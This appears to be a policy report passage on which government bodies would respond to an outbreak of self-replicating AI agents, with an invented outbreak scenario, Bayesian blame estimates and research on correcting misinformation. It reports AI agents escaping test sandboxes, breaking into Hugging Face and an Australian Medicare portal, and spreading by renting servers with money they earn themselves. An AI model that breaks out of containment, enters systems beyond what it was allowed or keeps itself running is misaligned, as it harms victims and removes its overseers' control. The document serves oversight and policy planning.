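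Agencies can form a temporary joint team, called a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, for an incident likely to do demonstrable harm to interests such as national security, the economy or public confidence. Any two of the agencies that regularly work on such incidents can request one. The team can bring in companies, state governments and foreign partners, but each agency keeps command of its own people.

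The directive defines a cyber incident by the danger it poses to computers and data, regardless of cause, and lists malfunction and human error among the threats to networks. An outbreak would therefore count as a cyber incident even if nobody had intended it.

The directive still appears to be in force. The FBI cited it in its September 2026 cyber strategy as the basis for leading threat response. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) cancelled two older directives on military and intelligence systems, but not this one.

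However, one of its three lead organisations has largely gone. In August 2025 ODNI announced that it was cutting back the intelligence center and moving its core functions elsewhere, arguing that other analysts already followed cyber threats. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Cutting Cyber Intelligence Undermines National Security* objects that the center also gave infrastructure companies monthly classified briefings, and notes that Congress never protected the center in law. If ODNI is right, other analysts could probably study an outbreak, but it is less clear who would brief the companies trying to stop it.

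**The FBI** has the widest powers. It can treat an intrusion as both a crime and espionage, run court-authorised operations against attackers' systems, and seize cryptocurrency, which would deprive self-sustaining agents of the money they need to keep running. It also has more than 20 cyber specialists in embassies, who could help if the investigation crossed borders. But the FBI's strategy describes the threat as coming from state-backed hackers and profit-seeking criminals, and treats AI as a tool they use. That description would not fit agents that had escaped from a company's test.

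**CISA** would warn defenders and help them recover, but it has shrunk. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that the agency had lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025. It had not replaced its chief AI officer and did not get early access to Anthropic's Mythos when other agencies did. Its acting director planned to hire more than 300 people, so it may have recovered somewhat since the May report. Some experts had doubted its effectiveness even before the cuts.

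**The National Security Agency (NSA)** collects foreign intelligence, so it would be a natural choice to lead the response if a foreign state had launched the agents. Under the 2026 memorandum, its director can issue emergency orders to protect *national security systems*, but these mainly serve military and intelligence work and don't include an ordinary hospital's network.

**The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)** knows the most about testing models. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes agreements that let CAISI test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before and after release. CAISI also leads a task force on AI and national security that began with experts from the NSA and the defence, energy and homeland security departments, among others, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety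 Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. But CAISI depends on developers' cooperation and cannot fine them. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes officials competing for control of AI policy around CAISI, and argues that a bill establishing it in law would offer some protection from political pressure.

The 2016 directive predates CAISI and doesn't make any agency responsible for examining an AI model, which is its most serious gap for an outbreak. FBI agents could trace the first server and CISA could warn hospitals, but nobody would be responsible for rerunning the model to find out why it spread.

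The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which the directive does not mention, took the most forceful action against a model in 2026. On 12 June, it placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Coleman (2026) explains in *Coleman's AI Policy Update* that Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer worldwide to be sure of complying. Amazon had reportedly shown officials how users could get round a model's safeguards. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with stronger filters, and Mythos 5 returned only for selected American organisations.

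Even without a law written for the purpose, the US government can have a closed model switched off, but not the downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June that year, also gave agencies new tasks, which the Congressional Research Service lists in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The Treasury, the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director were to form a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity, and several agencies were to develop classified tests and a voluntary scheme for government access to models before release. These measures might help prevent an outbreak, but they also increase the number of agencies that could expect a say in managing one.

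### Who acted after the Hugging Face intrusion

Both companies contacted law enforcement. Hugging Face did so before it knew who had attacked it, and an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had also communicated with other government authorities. Combs reports in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* that the FBI declined to comment and that the White House's cyber office had not replied to questions. Their silence is poor evidence that they did nothing, since the FBI often refuses to discuss its investigations.

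Legislators and state officials acted more publicly. A House subcommittee on cybersecurity asked OpenAI for a briefing, according to IST. By 4 August, a group of state attorneys general had demanded that the company preserve its records (Knowles, 2026, *AG Marshall joins 15-state demand for OpenAI records*). In their letter, they also told OpenAI to stop the tests that had led to the attack until it showed that it could run them safely.

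Alabama went further on 24 August, when Attorney General Steve Marshall announced a subpoena for all potentially relevant documents and data (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Marshall called the incident an "AI lab leak" and is investigating whether OpenAI broke the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act or other consumer protection laws.

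Consumer law is poorly suited to a break-in whose main victim was another AI company. But it gave Marshall the power to subpoena records of the warnings that OpenAI's staff missed, which METR's investigation did not cover. Officials will often pursue an outbreak under whatever law gives them access to evidence.

Some observers had expected a criminal case. Timnit Gebru, who directs the Distributed AI Research Institute, wrote that she would have expected someone to go to prison. KQED, a public broadcaster in California, asked Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, to imagine that a foreign state had carried out the same intrusion. He said people would call it espionage and expect an indictment or sanctions. The comparison shows how much the official response depends on who is thought to have launched the attack. Part of the difference is legal, though,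 since nobody at OpenAI is known to have ordered it.

California's frontier AI law did not require OpenAI to report its models' escape. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that since 1 January 2026, the largest developers have had to notify the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident". To qualify, an incident must have killed or injured someone or caused catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Even a required report would have gone to the state, not the public.

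Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED that he still considered it strong but that more work remained. The requirement of physical or catastrophic harm is a serious weakness in an outbreak, because agents could spread for weeks before they injured anyone, and those weeks would be the best time to stop them.

### Europe's regulator and Britain's testers

The European Union has a regulator with legal power over AI models, which the United States lacks. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Through its AI Office, the Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU and fine its developer up to 3% of yearly sales.

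The AI Office first used these powers to question developers. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about their agents' break-ins, but the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). It asked leading developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models, and whether they run models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

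In December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds that the investigations could open that month or be delayed until January, and that the Commission wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations in the EU. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

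The companies may be able to argue that the AI Act does not apply, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Several lawyers doubt that it covers break-ins that happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape. Bloomberg's sources countered that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks during internal research.

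The exemption fits OpenAI's unreleased prototype, which ran most of the agents, much better than it fits GPT-5.6 Sol. Coleman dates Sol's public release to 9 July, two days before the break-in began. If the Commission loses this argument, it would have little power over the tests that developers run with reduced guardrails, which are the most likely to let dangerous agents out. It would still have power over a developer whose model was already on sale in Europe when customers' agents began to spread.

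The slow pace is also a problem. The formal requests came about three months after the Hugging Face intrusion. National police forces and cyber agencies would have to deal with the infected machines while the Commission investigated the developer.

In the United Kingdom, the AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models, while the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, warns organisations about attacks and helps them respond. Neither is a police force, and neither can fine an AI developer.

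AISI has unusually good access to developers' models. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that in April it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, and released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. In an outbreak, AISI could help the cyber centre predict what the agents would try next. But its access depends on developers' goodwill, which a developer might withdraw once it became a suspect.

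AISI could also be a suspect, because agents in its own July tests attacked real targets. IST judged AISI's report on those tests the most comprehensive of that summer's disclosures, which is a good sign of AISI's honesty. But another body should still lead the investigation if an outbreak began in one of AISI's tests.

### When the government hears too late

A government can choose a lead agency only after it learns of an outbreak. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a portal holding data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to a November article in Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

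A delay like that would be far more dangerous if the agents were copying themselves. Anthropic expects copies of a small self-replicating model to double over days. Suppose they double every five days and nothing slows them. After $t$ days, the number of copies will have grown by a factor of

$$2^{t/5}$$

| Delay before the government hears | Growth in the number of copies |
|---|---|
| 3 days, the limit in a US law on infrastructure incidents | 1.5 times |
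| 15 days, the limit in California's AI law | 8 times |
| 60 days, slightly less than the shortest possible gap in the Medicare case | About 4,100 times |

The five-day figure is invented, and real growth would slow as the agents ran out of easy targets. The two periods also start at different points. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, whereas the Medicare gap begins at the breach and may include time when OpenAI had not noticed it. A reporting deadline cannot shorten the time before discovery, so developers would also have to monitor their agents.

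The three-day limit comes from a 2022 US law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. ExecutiveGov reported that the administration had delayed the final rules until May 2026. Even after they take effect, the rules would apply to victims such as power companies, which might not recognise that AI agents had attacked them, although the AI developer might know much sooner.

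Two proposals in Congress would put duties on developers. Astral Codex Ten describes one of them, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would require developers to report critical incidents, submit to audits and publish *safety cases*, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The bill would also override some state AI laws. If its definition of a critical incident were as narrow as California's, an incident like the Hugging Face intrusion could still go unreported.

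Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require AI companies to be able to turn off their systems quickly in response to threats, including a "loss of control scenario". This ability would be valuable if the agents ran on the company's own computers, but almost useless if they ran an open-weight model on captured machines. Officials would therefore need to know which model the agents used before relying on such a law.

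### What the rehearsals found

In April 2025, about 15 months before the Hugging Face intrusion, the Institute for Security and Technology ran a crisis exercise at a conference in Washington. Participants played American bodies such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign governments including China's. The organisers gave them ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier AI company, then added signs of foreign interference, infrastructure weaknesses and a possible Chinese breakthrough in AI.

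These additions made the exercise a good model of a framing contest, because an apparent accident began to look like a foreign attack while the players were still deciding what to do. *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), reports that the players struggled with conflicting priorities, gaps in what each institution could see, and verifying the intelligence. One participant, Peter Huang, concluded that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events. After another exercise in June, IST concluded that monitoring and response lagged well behind what AI systems could do.

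These are impressions from role-play, and IST published no measurements of how the teams performed. Huang's remark is also too broad for an outbreak, because the 2016 directive does provide a plan for the hacking. The remark is more accurate about the AI model, for which the directive has no plan.

RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes a scenario in which criminals exploited FlowGPT, a fictional model from a developer that the government had publicly backed. The government could not act against the developer without admitting its own mistake. Participants also had to decide when a rise in attacks became a national crisis. In the next stage, the organisers introduced an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, and the government lost the influence it had through the first developer.

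A ministry that had funded the developer would be a poor choice to lead the response, because it would have its own reasons to blame criminals or a foreign model.

### One agency or a joint team

A single lead agency could make decisions quickly, and the public would know whom to hold responsible. Somebody has to settle disputes, such as whether a hospital should wipe an infected server immediately or first let investigators copy the disk. With one agency in charge, developers would also receive one set of demands instead of overlapping letters from Congress, state prosecutors and regulators.

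No single body in the United States, the EU or the United Kingdom has all the necessary powers, and a lead agency chosen by the presumed cause could prove to be the wrong one within days. When OpenAI admitted on 21 July 2026 that the Hugging Face attackers were its own agents, a case that had seemed to belong to the FBI now seemed to be one for an AI regulator, which the United States does not have. Transferring a case at that point would waste time, but leaving it with the first agency could mean that nobody examined the model properly.

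A joint team can pursue several explanations of the outbreak at once, without first agreeing on a cause. Police can look for whoever launched the agents while the cyber agency warns potential victims and model testers study the agents. The FBI already uses what it calls a "best athlete" model for joint operations, in which the partner with the strongest authority, access or capability leads each phase.

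Members of a joint team can disagree indefinitely. Under the 2016 directive, the coordination group does not change who commands whom, so if the FBI wants to delay a warning that CISA wants to issue, neither can overrule the other. Copies could spread to thousands more machines while the agencies took the dispute to the White House.

The better arrangement for an outbreak is a joint team with one named coordinator, authorised by the president or prime minister to settle such disputes within hours. In the United States, the FBI, CISA and the intelligence agencies could keep their existing jobs. CAISI would add a fourth job by identifying the model, testing how it behaves and telling defenders what to expect. The directive allows other federal agencies to join a coordination group, so the White House could invite CAISI without waiting for Congress. CAISI would still need the FBI or a court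 to compel records from a developer that refused to cooperate.

The developer's engineers should help the team, since they may understand the agents better than anyone in government, but they should not be present when the team discusses whether their employer caused the outbreak.

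## Comparing what each account leads to

A joint team would have to make decisions every day without knowing the cause. The following fictional outbreak, with invented numbers, shows how the team's estimates might change as evidence arrives.

### An invented outbreak

On day 1, a hosting company discovers about 4,000 AI agents, some running on servers they have rented and others on machines they have hijacked. All use the same open-weight model, which somebody has altered to stop it refusing requests. The agents earn small sums by writing product descriptions and spend the money on more servers. Many leave a silly verse on the machines they hijack. By evening, a police spokesman has called them "a criminal network".

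The team puts the chance that a criminal launched the agents at 60%, a prankster at 20%, a state at 8% and an accidental release at 12%. In an accidental release, a company or laboratory would lose control of its own agents, perhaps after a trivial mistake. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) traces the Hugging Face intrusion to 8 May, when OpenAI gave an agent a task that depended on a web link but did not give it the internet access to open it.

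By day 5 there are about 6,000 agents, and defenders are removing copies almost as fast as new ones appear. Investigators have identified the model and found that the agents break in wherever they can. Both findings are about equally likely no matter who launched the agents, so they don't change the estimates of who did. Reporters and legislators are now demanding a culprit, but the team knows little more about who was responsible than it did on day 1.

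By day 20, investigators have traced the agents' wallets. All the money has gone on servers and new copies, and none has reached an outside party. The team estimates how likely this would be for each kind of launcher, multiplies that by the starting estimate, and divides each product by the total of 0.238:

| Launcher | Starting estimate | Chance that no money comes out by day 20 | Product | New estimate |
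|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | 60% | 0.05 | 0.030 | 13% |
| Prankster | 20% | 0.5 | 0.100 | 42% |
| State | 8% | 0.3 | 0.024 | 10% |
| Accidental release | 12% | 0.7 | 0.084 | 35% |

Later that day, a researcher finds a program that somebody posted on a public code site two days before the first known infection. Its introduction boasts that its agents will outlive whoever runs it, and its instructions match text from an infected machine. The team puts the chance of finding such a program at 0.02 if the launcher was a criminal, 0.4 for a prankster, 0.05 for a state and 0.01 for an accidental release. The chance that a prankster launched the agents becomes:

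$$\frac{0.42 \times 0.4}{0.13 \times 0.02 + 0.42 \times 0.4 + 0.10 \times 0.05 + 0.35 \times 0.01} = \frac{0.168}{0.179} \approx 94\%$$

The criminal, the favourite for nearly three weeks, is down to about 1%.

These inputs are illustrative, and the most doubtful is the 0.05. It is reasonable only if a criminal would almost certainly have taken some money within 20 days, but a patient one might let the population grow first. If the figure is 0.4 instead, crime is still the leading explanation after the wallets are traced, at 54%. Taking the program into account then raises the probability of a prankster to 85%, so the conclusion does not change.

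This conclusion might not hold if the launcher was a clever criminal. The calculation treats the two findings as independent once the launcher is known, but a criminal posing as a prankster would both post the program and delay collecting the money. If the chance of finding the program posted after a criminal launch is also ten times higher, at 0.2, the probabilities become 53% for a criminal and 44% for a prankster. The team should therefore find out who controlled the account that posted the program before announcing anything.

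The calculation also gives no chance to anyone missing from the list, such as a sincere believer in AI rights.

### What the launcher's name leaves open

Suppose police arrest the person who posted the program, a bored student, who confesses. The team now knows who launched the agents, but still not how much of the outbreak was due to the published model, the unpatched machines or hosting companies that rented servers without checking who was paying.

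The confession also reveals little about what the agents are pursuing now. If most new copies have stopped leaving the verse, the student's instructions might have allowed this, or the agents' aims might have drifted since launch.

The arrest would not stop the agents, because they pay for their own servers and no longer need the student. If officials announced that the case was solved, owners of vulnerable machines might stop patching them while 6,000 agents were still looking for somewhere to run.

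### Five remedies and their errors

Each account directs blame and resources somewhere different, so each does a different kind of damage if it is false.

| Account | Who gets the blame | Remedy that follows | Who gains | What goes wrong if the account is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crime | A gang | Arrests and seized money | AI developers | Police hunt for a gang while a laboratory repeats the test that let its agents out |
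| Prank | One person | A prosecution, perhaps a lenient one | The launcher, and anyone playing down the danger | Officials treat theft or spying as a nuisance |
| Foreign attack | A government | Sanctions or retaliation | Politicians who already wanted a harder line, and companies whose defences failed | An innocent state retaliates, or refuses to help remove copies from its networks |
| Reckless release | The model's developer | Limits on publishing models | Developers of closed models | Defenders lose useful models, and the weaknesses that let the agents in remain |
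| AI goals | The agents and whoever trained the model | Restrictions on the model, and more work on alignment | Safety campaigners, and a launcher who wants to share the blame | The launcher stays free and can release more agents |

Some of these mistakes are much easier to undo than others. A legislature can repeal a bad rule on publishing models, though defenders may have suffered in the meantime. A government that retaliates against the wrong country may start a conflict that it cannot end by apologizing. On day 20, before anyone found the program, the team put the chance that a state had launched the agents at 10%. That estimate would have justified asking intelligence agencies to keep looking, but it was far too low to justify sanctions.

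Officials could start on day 1 with the measures that all five accounts call for, such as removing agents and patching machines. They would need a well-supported account only to punish someone or change the law.

That is also when a mistaken account can do lasting damage. Boin and 't Hart (2022), in *From crisis to reform*, argue that whoever wins a framing contest chooses the path policy takes. They distinguish *exogenous* accounts, which put the causes outside the system, from *endogenous* ones, which treat a crisis as a symptom of the system's faults. Exogenous accounts make reform less likely. Blaming an outbreak on criminals or a foreign power might therefore lead to few new duties for AI developers, while blaming it on reckless release would encourage such duties. The AI-goals account could have either effect, depending on whether people saw the agents' behaviour as a freak event or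 as the result of how companies train their models.

Boin and 't Hart also warn against "over-learning" from a single crisis. A law designed around the student's prank might require people who download models to prove their identity, but that would do nothing about an outbreak that began inside a developer's own test.

### When a first account outlives its refutation

By day 20 the public would have been hearing about "a criminal network" for nearly three weeks. Some people might still believe in it after the student's confession.

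In Spain, a first account has lasted much longer than that. On 11 March 2004, ten bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed 192 people. Officials blamed the Basque separatist group ETA. MIT Center for International Studies' *Blame games* recounts that Spaniards learned on the morning of a national election that affiliates of Al-Qaeda had carried out the attack. The governing party lost. The investigation and trial disproved ETA's involvement, but The Irish Times' *How fake news about the Madrid bombings continues to divide Spanish politics* (2024) reports that one in three Spaniards still believes in it, according to Víctor Sampedro, an academic who has written a book about the aftermath.

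People blamed ETA for the Madrid bombings partly because it was familiar. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Why did the Madrid train bombings divide, not unite Spaniards* explains that the group's frequent attacks had drawn attention away from jihadist terrorism. After an outbreak, most people would probably find criminal hackers and hostile states much more familiar than self-sustaining AI agents.

Information can keep influencing people after it is retracted, which psychologists call the *continued influence effect*. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) reports a test of this on 435 people, using an invented news report about dead fish in a river that supplied a waterworks. One source blamed a company for dumping toxic waste, and another later said there was no evidence for this. Each source was either a reliable journalist or an unreliable blogger.

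Some participants learned how credible a source was before reading its statement. They held on to the accusation more if it came from a journalist, and gave it up more readily if a journalist retracted it. Participants who learned about the sources only after reading the statements were unaffected by credibility when tested 45 minutes later. Hey and colleagues conclude that people build a mental picture of an event as they read and do not fully revise it after a retraction. If so, a police spokesman's guess would be harder to correct than a blogger's, and officials should be more careful than bloggers.

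Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, combined 32 experiments with 6,527 participants and found that, on average, misinformation had only a slight influence after a correction ($r = -0.05$, where zero would mean none). Corrections worked less well if the false claim had come from a credible source, if people had heard it several times or if the correction was late. They worked better if they came from whoever had made the false claim.

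However, experiments probably make correction look easier than it is. An earlier analysis, *How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018), found that corrections had a much stronger effect on misinformation invented for a study ($r = 0.48$) than on real misinformation ($r = 0.14$). Misinformation about an outbreak would be real, and the police would have repeated their account for weeks.

Giving the first explanation may matter less than people in a framing contest assume. Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2015), in *He did it! She did it! No, she did not!*, gave participants two competing causes for an event and then retracted one. Participants relied more on the cause they had read about more recently, and retractions worked equally well on the first cause and the second. Officials therefore have good reason not to rush out a theory just to be first. An early account may last mainly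 because trusted people keep repeating it.

False accusations against a person may also be easier to correct than false explanations of an event. In *Did he or didn't he*, Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which participants read that a man called John had done something bad, such as having an affair with his best friend's wife, and then read a retraction. The accusation still affected opinions of John in one experiment, but participants fully discounted it in the other two. A wrongly suspected student's reputation might therefore recover after a correction. The paper also cites a study in which corrected allegations continued to hurt politicians from the party that participants opposed, so the reputation of a foreign government or an unpopular AI company might not recover.

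*Changing beliefs or changing behavior*, a review of ways to counter misinformation, says a good correction should also supply an explanation to replace the false one. This is because people often prefer a complete but false story to an incomplete one. If people wrongly believe a criminal gang was responsible, for example, the correction should say "A student launched the agents with this program" and not only "It was not a criminal gang." An experiment that tracked readers' eye movements, *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, found that corrections also worked better when they explicitly reminded readers of the original claim.

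The correction after the Hugging Face intrusion met most of these conditions. It came five days after the victim's first account and replaced an unknown attacker with a named company that had confessed. The new account was still incomplete. Eight days later, *OpenAI says the rogue agent that hacked Hugging Face also breached other services* (Moon, 2026) reported that the intrusion had not been limited to Hugging Face. After an outbreak, whoever launched the agents might never confess, and officials might have to withdraw an explanation without having a replacement. Belief in the first account would then probably last much longer.

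### What an inquiry changes

Governments often respond to a disputed crisis by appointing an inquiry. Boin, 't Hart and McConnell (2008) compared eight inquiries in *Conclusions*, the final chapter of a book of case studies, and judged that five had affected policy. Major changes to water regulation followed a judge's inquiry into contaminated water that made people ill in Walkerton, Canada. A judge who investigated the collapse of a banquet hall in Israel urged a major restructuring, but policy did not change. The eight inquiries were not a representative sample, so we can't assume that others affect policy as often.

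Boin and colleagues observe that experts can usually find the immediate cause of a disaster quickly, such as a faulty part or the person who last touched it. That cause is also easy to fix, by redesigning the part or dismissing the person. In the invented outbreak, the student is the immediate cause. An inquiry would be most useful if it examined the conditions that let one student's joke take over thousands of machines.

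Launching an inquiry is also one of the ways that people in office manage blame, according to *Blame Games in the Political Sphere* (Hinterleitner, 2020). Inquiries do not seem to make awkward subjects fade from attention sooner, though British critics often complain that ministers use them for that purpose. *Scything the grass* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2007) followed media coverage of 40 events in the UK between 1984 and 2003, and found that attention faded no faster after the government appointed an inquiry.

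Ministers control whether a British inquiry happens. Nuffield Foundation's *New report urges overhaul of UK public inquiries system* points out that they are often responsible for the institutions an inquiry would examine. Late starts are another problem. Institute for Government's *How government inquiries succeed* (2025) notes that several recent inquiries followed multiple investigations that had failed to get to the root of the matter, and that governments too often fail to deliver change afterwards.

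An inquiry may not end the argument either, as the Madrid case shows. But it can produce a public record that courts and legislators can use, even if many people reject it. After an outbreak, its terms should cover who launched the agents, what made the spread possible and what the agents were pursuing. If the terms cover only the launcher, the inquiry could finish without examining the machines or the model. The government should order everyone involved to preserve evidence without waiting to choose a chair.

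### Wording for the first day

Officials have to say something long before an inquiry reports. They can reduce the harm from an early mistake by giving separate answers about the launcher, the conditions and the agents' aims, so that a correction to one does not seem to overturn the others. In the invented outbreak, the team could have said on day 1:

> "We do not know who launched these agents. Criminals are the most likely explanation, but it could have been a prank, a state, an accident or something we have not considered. The agents use an altered copy of a published model and have entered poorly protected machines. We do not yet know how much the model and the poor protection each contributed to the outbreak. We also do not know whether the agents are still following their launcher's instructions. We are tracing the agents' money, and the results may change our view of who launched them."

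The last sentence specifies which part of the account is likely to change. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) found that a detailed warning about how retracted claims keep influencing people reduced participants' reliance on them. A general reminder that people do not always check facts before publishing them was less effective. A line such as "this is a developing situation" would probably do little. None of the experiments cited here tested official statements during a real emergency, so the advice is an inference.

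The phrase "something we have not considered" is there because of what happened in July 2026. Hugging Face made two guesses about the attackers' model, and both were wrong. It was careful to present them as guesses, but added that "either way, the attacker was bound by no usage policy", as if there were no other possibilities.

Careful wording on day 1 would not remove the need for a clear correction later. Walter and Murphy found that rebuttals had a stronger effect ($r = 0.38$) than warnings given in advance ($r = 0.16$). Once investigators had confirmed who posted the program, the team could say:

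> "On day 1 we said that criminals had probably launched the agents. That was wrong. A student launched them as a joke, using a program posted two days earlier. The student is in custody, but about 6,000 agents are still running and can continue without the student. Please keep patching your machines. We are still investigating what made the outbreak possible and what the agents are now trying to do."

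This correction repeats the mistaken claim to replace it, and it comes from the people who made the claim. It also avoids implying that the arrest ended the outbreak.

The name that officials give the agents also matters, because headlines would leave out most of these qualifications. "Agents of unknown origin" would have been accurate on day 1 and on day 5. "A criminal network" included a guess about who launched the agents, and people spread that guess whenever they repeated the name.
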